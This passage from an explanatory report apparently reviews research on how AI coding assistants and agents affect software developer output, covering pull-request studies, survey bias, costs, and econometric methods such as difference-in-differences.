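They then tested other explanations. If engineers were just more active with AI in general in some weeks, use of Microsoft's AI assistant in programs such as Word and Teams should also have gone with more pull requests, but the difference was about 3% at most. If a team deadline had caused both the Copilot use and the extra output, an engineer's colleagues should have opened many more pull requests in the same weeks, but they opened only 1% to 2% more. Engineers also weren't just splitting the same work into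 smaller pieces, because the increase was greatest for pull requests that touched seven or more files, at 70% in the weeks of heaviest use.

These checks make it less likely that busy weeks explain the whole difference. Heilman and colleagues acknowledge that the checks can't rule out the effect of weeks when tasks were clearer or the engineer was more motivated. Task clarity is a serious alternative explanation because a clear task is easier to finish and easier to hand to an AI tool.

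The 41% is also higher than Copilot's average effect would be, because it compares the weeks of heaviest use with weeks of no use, and engineers spent fewer than a quarter of their weeks at the highest level. Weighting each row of the table by its share of weeks gives an average of about 23% more pull requests, even if Copilot caused the whole difference.

In a later Microsoft study, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) examined agents that developers run from the command line, a window for typed instructions. They compared engineers who used Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in the week of January 5, 2026 with a prediction of how many pull requests those engineers would have merged without either tool, based on the output of engineers who never adopted one. Over the next 115 days, the adopters merged 24% more than predicted, with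 a range of 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a decline that could be due to chance.

To test their method, Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the calculation as if the agents had arrived on October 6, 2025. They found a difference of about −1%, close to the zero expected when no agents had arrived. Early adopters and other engineers had therefore been following similar trends. But the adopters chose when to start, and some may have started because they were beginning a project that suited agents.

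The same study also found that engineers merged 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on five or more days than in weeks when they didn't use one. This larger estimate deserves less weight, because someone who takes Thursday and Friday off can't use an agent on five working days that week and will usually merge less as well. Heilman and colleagues avoided this problem by counting interactions. When they counted days of use instead, their estimate rose from 41% to 54%.

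Comparisons between tools need similar care. Engineers who used only Copilot CLI merged 25% more in weeks when they used it, while those who used only Claude Code merged 11% more. Yet developers elsewhere generally rated Claude Code higher for this kind of work. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that engineers used the two for different tasks, or that Copilot CLI fits the way Microsoft works. They disclose that they work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. A company that wants to know which agent is better should assign them at random, because usage records don't separate the quality of each tool from the kinds of work people gave it.

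### The gap between felt and measured speed

Surveys are cheaper than either method and produce the highest estimates. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, about the effect of AI on their work. The median respondent reported a speed gain of 3x, meaning that the same tasks would have taken three times as long without AI. By comparison, returning developers in METR's second trial saved 18% of their time, a speed gain of about 1.2x.

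The survey and the trial cover different people and tasks, so the gap between 3x and 1.2x does not measure how much people exaggerate. METR's first trial is more informative because it recorded both how much developers thought AI sped them up and how long their work actually took. They overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* describes another trial, with a narrow and well-defined task, in which participants estimated a gain of about 35% and the real gain was larger. Because people can also underestimate the gain, it would be a mistake to subtract 40 points from whatever employees report.

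One likely reason for the error is that people mistake less effort for less time. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,237 participants on simple mental tasks. People predicted fairly accurately how long they would need alone, but expected to be much faster with AI than they were. AI made no difference to the time, though those who used it said the work took less effort. The tasks were far simpler than programming, but a developer who waits for an agent also does less typing and searching, and may therefore underestimate how long the work took.

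Lower effort may be a good reason to keep a tool even if it saves no time. The students in the tic-tac-toe experiment preferred the agent even though they felt they understood their code less well. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR considers that figure weak evidence because it relied on an AI model's guesses at people's salaries and the answers varied widely.

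The survey has other weaknesses. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made them more realistic, or it may have led them to overcorrect. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of 10x or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public results for two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains.

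Developers can still tell a company which tasks they hand to agents and where the agents get stuck, even if they misjudge the hours saved. METR suggests estimating the size of the gain by asking managers, or people who study productivity, about the employees at their company.

### When faster work is worth less

METR asked respondents in three different ways how much more valuable AI had made their work. The median answers were between 1.4x and 2x, well below the 3x they reported for speed. Both estimates can be true of the same person, because AI changes which tasks people do as well as how fast they do them.

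In a note on this effect, known as task substitution, METR (2026) imagines an engineer who works eight hours a day and writes four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but does not change the time for a document. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

The gain depends on which list of tasks one uses. The old list, four documents and four pull requests, took eight hours without AI and takes six with it, so the engineer does it 33% faster. The new list, four documents and eight pull requests, takes eight hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, a gain of 50%. The gain in value lies between the two, because the additional pull requests are worth something but were not worth an hour each before. METR assumes that value is the square root of documents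 times pull requests, so that too many of one kind add little. Value then rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%.

The gap widens as AI gets better at some tasks but not others. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the same calculation gives 67% for the old list, 200% for the new one and 124% for value. This ordering depends on people knowing where AI helps and choosing their tasks sensibly. An engineer who wrongly believes AI is fast at a task may do more of it and lose time.

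METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that people do only because AI has made it easy. Jonas's nightly rewrite of the documentation is an example. It might have taken him a day by hand, so an estimate of the time saved would count a full day every night, even if nobody read the new version and the shop therefore gained nothing.

Suppose Mira would have skipped two of her four AI-friendly tasks if she'd had to do them by hand. On the other eight of her ten tasks, AI reduces 80 hours to 60, a saving of 25%. The 34% saving for all ten includes 14 hours saved on the two she would have skipped. A trial that loses AI-friendly tasks will understate the time AI saves, but some of the savings it misses may be worth little to the company.

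Such tasks can be a large part of what people do with agents. METR had an AI model use transcripts from seven of its staff members to estimate how long the finished work would have taken without AI. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times the time the staff actually spent. METR regards these as upper limits on the real gain. In a check of eight pull requests by one person, three and a half were work the person would not have done without AI, and they made up about 47% of the estimated time. The transcripts also leave out the rest of the day. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight hours, an overall speedup of 2.5x.

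Epoch AI, a research group, applied a similar method to the public repository of OpenAI's Codex. Three AI models estimated how long each merged pull request would take an experienced engineer without AI, and Epoch AI added up the estimates for each of 41 core contributors by day. In the second quarter of 2026, the total exceeded 24 hours on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. No person could do that much work by hand in a day, so agents are clearly adding output. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without agents the contributors would have built less or built it differently.

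A company can run a simple version of this check on its own work. It can take 50 pull requests from the past month that agents helped write and ask the developers which ones they would have written without an agent. For the rest, it can check whether anyone has used the result.

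## A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by adopting AI. The company measured progress by the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. By April 2026, with two months left, that number was 2.31 times its level in early 2025.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's internal records to find out how much of the increase came from AI. The company, which the paper does not name, supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. It sells software to other businesses and has several hundred engineers. Conditions there are unusually good for agents, since much of the code is recent and the company pays for AI coding tools without limiting anyone's token use. The researchers chose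 it because the large gains that executives promise should appear there if they appear anywhere.

The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, along with each developer's monthly use of Cursor and Claude Code. To follow individuals over time, the researchers kept the 564 developers who were active in at least three months. Of these, 451 used one of the two tools at some point, and the logs record no use by the other 113.

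### Separating AI from everything else that changed

The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month between January and April 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. New hires don't explain the rise, because the 246 developers who were active throughout the period increased their output even more, to 2.3 times its earlier level. But much else changed in that year, including the product, the AI models and the pressure from management, so the before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of using AI. Comparing developers who use AI with those who don't can't isolate it either, since the early users opened far more pull requests even before they started using AI.

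Difference-in-differences deals with both problems by comparing changes instead of levels. Suppose Mira starts using an agent in September and Jonas does not. Between August and October, Mira's monthly pull requests rise from 10 to 15, a factor of 1.5, and Jonas's rise from 8 to 10, a factor of 1.25. If Mira's output would have grown by the same factor as Jonas's had she not used the agent, the agent accounts for the remaining factor of 1.5 ÷ 1.25 = 1.2, or 20% more pull requests.

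The textbook formula, as given by de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2021), in *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, uses subtraction:

DID = (Yₛ,₂ − Yₛ,₁) − (Yₙ,₂ − Yₙ,₁)

Y is the outcome, s is the group that starts using the tool between period 1 and period 2, and n is the group that does not. If Y is the natural logarithm of the number of pull requests, the subtraction gives the same answer as the division above. Mira's logarithm rises by 0.405 and Jonas's by 0.223. The difference is 0.182, and e^0.182 is 1.2.

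All of this assumes that Mira's and Jonas's output would have followed parallel trends without the agent. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, call this assumption "fundamentally untestable", because nobody can observe what Mira would have done in October without an agent. Researchers can only check whether the two groups moved in parallel beforehand. At the company, developers' output was flat relative to their colleagues' in the months before they first used AI, and rose afterward.

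The method can't measure the effect of the email because everyone received it in the same month, so there was no comparison group. The effect of first using AI is easier to study because developers started at different times. Some had started using Cursor before the email, and most began with Claude Code in the months after it. Economists call a design that uses these timing differences staggered difference-in-differences.

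### The regression and what it found

He and colleagues estimate the effect for all developers at once with this equation:

log(yᵢₜ) = αᵢ + β₁ · Adoptedᵢₜ + β₂ · Postₜ + εᵢₜ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| yᵢₜ | Number of pull requests developer i opened in month t |
| αᵢ | Developer i's usual level, which covers lasting differences in skill or role |
| Adoptedᵢₜ | 1 in months when the logs record developer i using Cursor or Claude Code, otherwise 0 |
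| β₁ | Average change in the developer's output in months with AI |
| Postₜ | 1 in months after the June 2025 email, otherwise 0 |
| β₂ | Change after the email that all developers shared |
| εᵢₜ | Whatever the other terms leave unexplained |

The equation uses logarithms, so a coefficient of b corresponds to multiplying the number of pull requests by e^b. The estimate for β₁ is 0.354, which means 1.42 times as many pull requests in months with AI. The estimate for β₂ is 0.093, or about 10% more after the email, so the date of the mandate made little difference by itself.

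A single average for all months with AI doesn't show whether the gain increases with practice, so the researchers added a term for the logarithm of all the lines of code a developer had written with AI up to the previous month. They also ran a stricter version that replaces Postₜ with a separate term for every calendar month. That version compares each developer only with colleagues in the same month, which removes the effect of anything that raised everyone's output at once, such as a new model or a deadline. The table gives the results at the level of AI use the company had reached in April 2026. Effects can be combined by adding their log points or multiplying their multiples.

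| Part of the change | One term for the months after the email | A term for every month |
|---|---|---|
| First use of AI | 0.14 (1.15x) | 0.11 (1.12x) |
| Accumulated use | 0.45 (1.57x) | 0.27 (1.31x) |
| Email | −0.05 (0.95x) | Covered by the monthly terms |
| Total | 0.54 (1.72x) | 0.38 (1.46x) |

He and colleagues take 1.46x as their main estimate. The raw figure of 2.09x, about 1.4 times as large, includes the effects of every company-wide change between early 2025 and April 2026, whether or not it had to do with AI. Some of the difference may still come from AI, for instance from better models that helped everyone in the same month, but the monthly terms do not separate such effects from other causes.

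A 46% increase is close to the 41% that Heilman and colleagues found at Microsoft in weeks of heaviest Copilot use. It is still a large effect, and most of it comes from accumulated use, since first use was associated with only about 12% more pull requests.

The gain also appears to have been gradual. Counting from each developer's first month with AI, output was 1.51 times its earlier level after three months, 1.55 times after six and 1.99 times after nine. These figures come from a model without the monthly terms, so they are closer to the raw increase than to the main estimate. The data end in April 2026, so the nine-month figure can include only people who had started by July 2025. Many of them reached their ninth month just as output was rising steeply across the company.

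There are two reasons to be careful about crediting practice with the higher output. First, a developer who ships more code also accumulates more AI-written lines, so high output may cause heavy use as well as result from it. He and colleagues call this part of the result an association and trust its direction more than its size. Second, the model uses the logarithm of accumulated AI-written lines. Under the stricter version, each doubling goes with less than 2% more pull requests, so the first thousand lines contribute more than all the later ones together. An agent can write a thousand lines within days, so some of what the model counts as accumulated use may be an early effect that the term for first use did not capture.

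Better models are another possible explanation, because Anthropic released three new generations of Claude while the company's use was growing. The researchers tried to measure a jump in output after each release, but estimated a fall after the first two and an implausible 85% rise after the third. They then repeated the analysis with a made-up release in August 2025 and found an effect about as large as those of the first two real releases. The company's data therefore can't show how much of the gain came from developers learning to use agents and how much from agents improving.

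### Why two stricter methods give less

When people start using a tool at different times, a standard regression also compares late starters with people who started earlier. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille call these "forbidden comparisons" because they give wrong results when the effect changes over time. Suppose AI raises Mira's output by 10% in her first month of using it and by 30% in her second. Jonas starts in the second month and gains 10%. Mira's output has grown by 18% since the month before (1.3 ÷ 1.1), so comparing him with her makes it look as if AI reduced his output by 7%.

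Two newer methods avoid this by comparing users only with people who have not started. Callaway and Sant'Anna estimate a separate effect for each group that began in the same month, follow it through the later months, and average the results. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021) uses only observations made without the tool to predict what each user would have done without it, then averages the differences between the predicted and actual outcomes. He and colleagues applied both methods to their data, and the table compares the results with those of their own regressions. Each figure is an average over all months with AI, so the main estimate's counterpart in the table is 1.22x, not 1.46x.

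| Method | Log points | Multiple | Clearly different from no effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One term for the months after the email | 0.354 | 1.42x | Yes |
| A term for every month | 0.201 | 1.22x | Yes |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | 0.162 | 1.18x | No |
| *Revisiting Event Study Designs* | 0.132 | 1.14x | Borderline |

This result is surprising because the forbidden comparison in the example with Mira and Jonas makes AI look worse than it is, so leaving out such comparisons should have raised the estimate. He and colleagues attribute the drop to the steep rise in early 2026, when developers who had not yet started using AI were also opening more pull requests. Both newer methods treat a rise shared by these developers as a general trend rather than an effect of AI. The researchers argue that this understates an effect that grows with use.

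Their argument is only partly convincing. If people who were not using AI also became more productive in early 2026, something else must have contributed, and a good method should remove its effect. But some of those people probably were using AI. Of the 113 developers with no recorded use, 36 had written at least one pull request that the company attributed to AI. The logs cover only Cursor and Claude Code, and the company also had other tools, including agents it had built itself.

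When He and colleagues counted these 36 developers as users and corrected the starting dates of 87 others, the estimate from their first regression rose from 1.42x to 1.51x. The mistake probably matters more for the two stricter methods, which depend entirely on a comparison group without AI. By 2026 the company hardly had such a group, since about 90% of its pull requests carried the AI label. Most of the evidence supports a real gain, but its average size could be anywhere from about 14% to 50%, depending on the method and on who counts as a user.

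### Checking whether developers gamed the target

When a company makes merged pull requests its target, developers can raise the count by splitting one change into several, an example of Goodhart's law. He and colleagues checked for this by examining the timing of the gain, the size of the changes, the kind of work and the hours.

If developers had merely been responding to pressure, their output should have risen soon after the email, whether or not they used AI. It rose only slightly then, and each developer's main gain began when they first used AI. A general reaction to the target is therefore unlikely to explain the main gains. However, some keen developers could have started using an agent and splitting their pull requests in the same month.

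Pull requests grew, whereas splitting work into more of them would have made them smaller. The median rose from 35 changed lines in early 2025 to 61 in April 2026, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. The average number of lines each developer changed in a month more than doubled, from 5,246 to 12,505. The number of files in a pull request stayed about the same.

These figures are weaker evidence about pull request size than they appear, because agents may write more lines for the same task. When the researchers compared developers within the same calendar month, AI users opened about 15% more pull requests but changed only about 6% more lines, and the increase in lines is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Still, the average pull request didn't shrink in that comparison either, so most of the gain probably didn't come from splitting work into smaller pull requests.

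Developers could also have padded the count with easy work, such as updating the outside software that the product depends on. To test this, He and colleagues classified pull requests by their titles and branch names. At April 2026 levels of AI use, developers opened 2.1 times as many pull requests for new features as they would have without AI, 2.6 times as many for bug fixes and 1.9 times as many for maintenance. Maintenance grew about as much as pull requests overall, which increased by a factor of 1.8. The records don't show whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or ones that agents had just introduced.

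A third of the pull requests had titles that fit none of these categories, and this group grew the least, to 1.2 times its earlier size. AI tools write more regular titles than people do. The researchers could classify 78% of pull requests with the AI label by title, compared with 63% of the rest. Some of the apparent growth in features and fixes may therefore be work that would previously have gone unclassified. This does not affect the total or the finding that maintenance did not displace other work.

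The last check concerns working time, because longer hours can raise output without raising productivity. He and colleagues had no timesheets, so they used the times when developers opened pull requests, made commits and wrote reviews.

| Average per developer | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Days with activity in a month | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| Weekend days with activity in a month | 0.29 | 0.59 |
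| Share of activity outside usual hours | 7% | 11% |
| Hours from first to last activity in a day | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Pull requests per active day | 1.4 | 2.5 |

Additional active days account for about a third of the jump at first use and about a fifth of the total gain at April 2026 levels of use. The researchers regard these shares as upper limits, because every additional pull request leaves a timestamp that can make an otherwise inactive day count as active.

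But that fifth counts only additional days, not longer ones. At April 2026 levels of AI use, the time between a developer's first and last activity of the day was about 1.1 hours longer than it would have been without AI. If developers had worked for all of that extra time, longer days and additional days together would explain more than half of the gain. That estimate is surely too high, because a developer who records more events in a day will tend to have an earlier first event and a later last one. A developer may also start an agent before breakfast and check the result after dinner without working much in between. The timestamps don't show how much longer people worked, but a company with an output target has reason to ask.

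The four checks make it unlikely that developers simply manipulated the count, but they don't measure what the additional code achieved.

### Newer code, older code and managers

The company's average combines very different results for newer and older repositories. In repositories created since 2022, developers opened 44% more pull requests once they used AI. In older repositories the increase was 12%, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The difference between the two increases is statistically significant. Age may not be the only reason for it, because the newer repositories also use more modern technology, which agents may handle better.

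This fits the slowdown that METR's first trial found on established projects. A company whose product is built on fifteen-year-old code should expect less than this company's average, and should measure old and new code separately. Otherwise, managers may blame the people who maintain the old system for using agents badly.

Engineers at the lowest level of seniority opened 27% more pull requests with AI, and those at the three levels above them opened between 38% and 42% more, but the differences between the four levels could be due to chance. Managers opened 86% more. He and colleagues think that AI is letting managers who had written little code contribute again.

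A large percentage increase is easier to reach from a low starting point. A manager who goes from two pull requests a month to four has doubled their output, but an engineer who goes from 30 to 42 has added six times as many. The managers' figure is also based on only 42 people. Still, Murphy-Hill and colleagues found a similar pattern at Microsoft. Mid-level engineers there merged about 21% more pull requests in weeks when they used a command-line agent on three days, and more senior managers had larger gains. More junior engineers also had larger gains, which the other company's data do not confirm.

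Managers who spend more time directing agents have less time for their other duties. Pull request counts don't measure whether those duties suffered, so they can't show whether managers should spend more time on code.

### What the additional pull requests cost

Spending grew much faster than output. In July 2025, when the company's records of Claude Code begin, the average developer used $42 worth of tokens a month. By April 2026, the average was $856, about 20 times as much. Over the same period, pull requests per developer rose to 1.7 times their earlier level. Spending per pull request therefore rose about twelvefold, from roughly $1.60 to $19.

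The $19 is an average over all pull requests, including those developers would have opened anyway. If AI raised output to 1.46 times what it would have been, about 14 of the 44 pull requests in April 2026 would not exist without it. Dividing the full token cost among only those 14 gives about $61 each. That is cheap for a change that would have taken a developer half a day, provided someone needed it.

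Neither figure includes the time people spent reviewing the additional changes, so both understate the full cost. The twelvefold increase probably overstates how fast the company's AI spending grew, because the records omit the cost of Cursor. Many developers still used Cursor in July 2025, and the company dropped it in February 2026, so part of the rise from $42 reflects the switch away from Cursor.

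Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* that ten times the spending went with at most 76% more output at the company with the mandate. (Agarwal worked on both studies.) That calculation uses the 2.09x increase, which began several months before the spending records do. Using the 1.7x increase for the months the records cover, the figure is about 50%.

They found an even weaker relation among 404 engineers at JetBrains, whom they followed for five weeks in the summer of 2026. JetBrains had set no target for AI use. Engineers made only about 10% more commits in weeks when they used twice as many tokens as usual. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, heavy spending was at least 39 times as high as light spending. A manager can therefore learn very little about what an engineer produced in a week from what the engineer's agent cost.

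But the remaining tokens weren't necessarily wasted. In 89% of the answers to a survey at JetBrains, technical staff said they had used the agent for something other than coding, most often to analyze data, brainstorm or research a topic. Dividing the whole bill by the number of pull requests counts all of this work as part of the cost of the code. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that up to two fifths of the tokens did not vary with the number of commits. They can't tell how many of those tokens went to useful research and how many to failed attempts, because the logs record only the number of tokens.

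Cost per pull request is therefore a poor basis for a budget. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents? (2026)*, which simulates teams of people and agents, recommends using the total cost per delivered feature, including the cost of bugs that reach customers. In the simulation, spending on tokens was highest relative to developers' pay when the agents were least capable, and in most of those cases the team would have cost less without them. To use this measure, a company needs to record which pull requests belong to which feature and include developers' and reviewers' time, which may cost far more than the tokens.

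### What one company can establish about mandates

The case shows that a company can double its pull requests within a year, which earlier field studies gave little reason to expect. It is much weaker evidence of what a mandate contributes, because everyone received the email at once and there is no similar company without such an email for comparison. He and colleagues describe the mandate as a catalyst because many developers started using AI in the months after it. But Claude Code was spreading at the same time, and the company was already strongly encouraging its developers to use AI, so many of them might have started without a target.

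The use of agents can also spread between colleagues. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that at Microsoft, an engineer's odds of trying Copilot CLI in a given week were more than three times as high when over a quarter of the engineers under the same second-level manager had recently used it as when none had. The odds were 82% higher if the engineer's own manager used it. Similar people often work together, so these figures may overstate colleagues' influence. Even so, a company that wants more people to try agents can start by having managers and respected colleagues show how they use them. This is less likely to distort the work than an output target.

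The researchers picked this company for its favorable conditions and regard their estimates as an upper bound, not an industry average. A company with old code and a fixed token budget should not plan for its output to double. The known cases may also be biased toward success, since a company whose mandate failed has less reason to open its records to researchers.

Data from many companies help with some of these problems. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) use difference-in-differences to compare 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. They also find that the tools raise coding productivity, but only part of the gain shows up in the firms' software output. Because the study compares firms by when they adopted the tools, it doesn't isolate the effect of requiring people to use them.

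A large company could measure that effect by giving all its divisions the same tools and training but setting the target in some of them several months before the others. It would have to choose the first divisions at random, since managers who volunteer are likely to lead the most eager teams. It should also wait long enough before comparing the divisions. At the company He and colleagues studied, first use was associated with a gain of about 12%, so a comparison after one month could easily miss an effect that takes most of a year to develop.

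## From more code to more released software

The company that doubled its output measured that output in merged pull requests, which do nothing for customers until the company releases them. If testing and releasing changes still take as much human time, faster coding may only lengthen the queue of changes waiting for release.

Demirer and colleagues measured how much of the gain from AI reaches each stage from writing code to releasing software, using the public GitHub work of more than 100,000 developers and Microsoft's records of who used Copilot. Together, autocomplete, supervised agents and autonomous agents raised commits by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases by 30%.

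### How much of the gain reaches a release

The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. The match had opened a pull request on the same date or in the same week of that year, and had made about as many commits in the previous eleven weeks. The researchers chose matches from a year earlier because many developers who seem to work without AI use it in private projects, where outsiders can't see it. They then compared how far each developer's output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption had moved from its earlier average. The first weeks are less reliable because people often adopt a tool during a busy spell and are still experimenting with it.

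| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Agents working alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | about 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | about 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | about 30% |

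Developers who start using a supervised agent change more than eight times as many lines as before, but their projects have only 20% more releases. Agents tend to write longer code for the same task, which may explain part of the drop after the table's first row, but it doesn't explain why commits double while releases rise by only 20%.

The last column is the sum of the other three. The autocomplete users in the study adopted that tool in 2022, and the agent users adopted theirs in 2025, so the researchers never observed one group of developers whose releases rose by 30%. The 30% also includes nothing from agents working alone, because those agents could not publish releases.

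The percentages describe the average developer's gain, not the growth in total output. If Mira goes from two commits a week to four and Jonas from 40 to 44, their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 14% more commits. The typical adopter had been making only two or three public commits a week. Among the 10% of developers who had been most active on each measure, supervised agents raised commits by 12% and pull requests by 9%, and had no detectable effect on releases. Full-time professionals are probably closer to this group than to the average, so a company should expect much smaller gains than those in the table.

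The release figure is the least certain one. It includes only developers whose projects had a release in the eleven weeks before adoption, about 12% of those in the estimate for commits, so it leaves out anyone who released software for the first time with the help of an agent. For each week, Demirer and colleagues count how many of the projects a developer worked on in the past twelve weeks had a release. A developer who contributes to more projects will therefore tend to have a higher count, even if none of those projects has more frequent releases. Since the number of projects rose by 26%, this could account for much of the 20% rise in releases.

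The change in releases also varied widely by tool. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code, but hardly at all among those who adopted Codex or GitHub's supervised agent.

Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis for Docker to check whether people adopt tools when they are about to be busy. Docker packages a program so that it runs the same way on any machine, and it does not use AI. Developers who adopted Docker changed 183% more lines, made 23% more commits and had 12% more releases. Docker may make developers more productive, so the researchers treat these figures as an upper limit on the error in their method.

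Commits rose 109% with supervised agents, far more than the 23% with Docker. Releases rose 20% with supervised agents and 12% with Docker, a difference small enough to be chance, and 10% with autocomplete. The study is therefore good evidence that agents increase coding activity much more than releases, but only weak evidence that they increase releases at all. Docker's figures also fall steeply from lines of code to releases, so some of the decline in the table may be unrelated to AI.

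### The bottleneck argument

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which software passes through the six stages in the table. Each stage after the first combines the output of the previous stage with the effort of the people working at that stage. Code review, for example, requires both pull requests and reviewers' time. If AI produces more pull requests but reviewers have no more time, the output of the review stage depends on how well extra pull requests can substitute for extra time.

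Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. When it is 0, the two inputs are useful only in a fixed proportion, like left and right shoes. When it is above 1, plenty of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which means additional code is a poor replacement for the human work that comes after it.

The pass-through formula gives the gain at one stage when the output of the stage before it has increased:

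G = (θ · A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Factor by which output rose at the previous stage |
| G | Factor by which output rises at this stage |
| θ | Upstream weight: the percentage rise at this stage for a small 1% rise at the previous one |
| σ | Elasticity of substitution between the previous stage's output and human effort |

Suppose agents triple the output of one stage, so A is 3, and the upstream weight is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration. With an elasticity of 0.25, ρ is −3. Three to the power of −3 is 0.037. Half of that is 0.0185, and adding 0.5 gives 0.5185. Raising this to the power of −1/3 gives 1.24, so the next stage produces about 24% more. Replacing 3 with 1.24 in the formula gives a gain of about 10% at the stage after that.

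Even with unlimited code, the next stage could never produce more than 26% above its earlier level, because as A grows, A^−3 approaches zero and the formula approaches 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26. This limit is very sensitive to the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, the stage could at most double its output, and at 0.75 it could produce at most eight times as much. At 1 or above, there would be no limit.

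Demirer and colleagues estimated both numbers from the autocomplete results, because autocomplete helps only with writing lines of code. The best fit was an elasticity of 0.25 and an upstream weight of 0.75, which lets more of the gain through than the 0.5 in the example. The table applies the formula with these values first to the measured rise in lines of code, then at each later stage.

| Stage | Autocomplete, model | Autocomplete, measured | Supervised agents, model | Supervised agents, measured |
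|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 54% | 51% | 58% | 187% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% | 32% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% | 20% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 13% | 14% | 13% | 26% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% | 9% | 20% |

The model predicts the same 9% rise in releases for autocomplete and supervised agents, although the agents add more than three times as many lines. Autocomplete alone had already produced nearly all the increase in releases that could come from writing more lines. If the model is right, supervised agents did better than predicted because they also help with later work, for instance by editing several files at once or summarizing changes for a reviewer.

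A tool's effect on releases therefore depends heavily on the stage at which it helps. With the fitted values, a tool that tripled lines of code would raise releases by about 9%. One that had no effect on coding but raised finished pull requests by 30% would raise releases by about 13%.

The close fit for autocomplete is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose two numbers to match five results that mostly decline. Docker's results also decline, and a shortage of reviewers isn't a plausible explanation for them. Directly observing what happens after developers open a pull request is a better test of the bottleneck.

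### When people or agents do more of the later work

The formula assumes that human effort at the later stages stays fixed. Demirer and colleagues call this a significant simplification, since a developer who saves time on coding can spend it on testing or preparing a release. In the example with a weight of 0.5, tripling the previous stage's output raises the next stage's output by 24%. Raising human effort at that next stage by half, with no more code coming in, raises its output by 16%. Doing both raises it by 82%, because extra human effort adds far more when there is plenty of code to work on.

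This objection doesn't change the measured results, because developers in the study could spend the time they saved however they liked. The 20% rise in releases therefore already includes the effect of any time they moved to later stages. The objection does weaken the elasticity estimate, since the calculation treats developers' effort as constant when it may have changed.

Interviewed by Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer advises companies to make coding teams smaller and move resources to merging, releasing and maintaining software. Demirer also suggests using AI to remove delays outside the code, such as approval paperwork. If changes at the shop wait a week for release approval, an agent that prepares the approval documents may help customers more than a second coding agent.

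Many companies now also use agents to review pull requests, and some let them install changes on live systems. In the model, this raises output only to the extent that it saves human time. If a person has to check everything an agent does, the hours available for checking still limit output. A stage stops limiting output only when the agent's work there needs no human check, and the stages that still need people then set the limit.

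The results may therefore be out of date for companies that have automated review and release. The study followed people who adopted agents in 2025, but only until early 2026. Agents were already improving during that time. Among the earliest adopters of Claude Code, the gain in commits was stable for months, then rose sharply after Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model in November 2025. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that the increase came more from better models than from practice. They expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as agents take on later stages, but they have not yet measured how much it has narrowed.

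### Results from private companies

The study relies on public code, while most companies keep theirs private. According to GitHub's internal data for November 2025, only 24% of the people who used its autonomous agent had done so in a public repository, where the researchers could detect it. Volunteers on a public project may also have less time for reviews, or less reason to publish a release, than a company with paying customers.

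Chen and Stratton best answer this objection, because their data come from inside 718 firms. The firms use Jellyfish, a service that combines records of coding, tasks and meetings. It logged about 300 million events from 700,000 workers between January 2021 and March 2026.

After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These gains are much smaller than those on GitHub, partly because they average over whole firms, including engineers who didn't use the agents. Earlier AI assistants, which suggest code or answer questions, raised the same measures by 12%, 9% and 5%, but only the rise in commits was clearly different from zero.

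Chen and Stratton measured what the firms delivered by counting resolved issues and completed epics. Firms close an issue once the work is running on the live system, and an epic is a larger project or feature that groups many issues. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increases could be due to chance. The data rule out a rise in output of more than 12% from agents.

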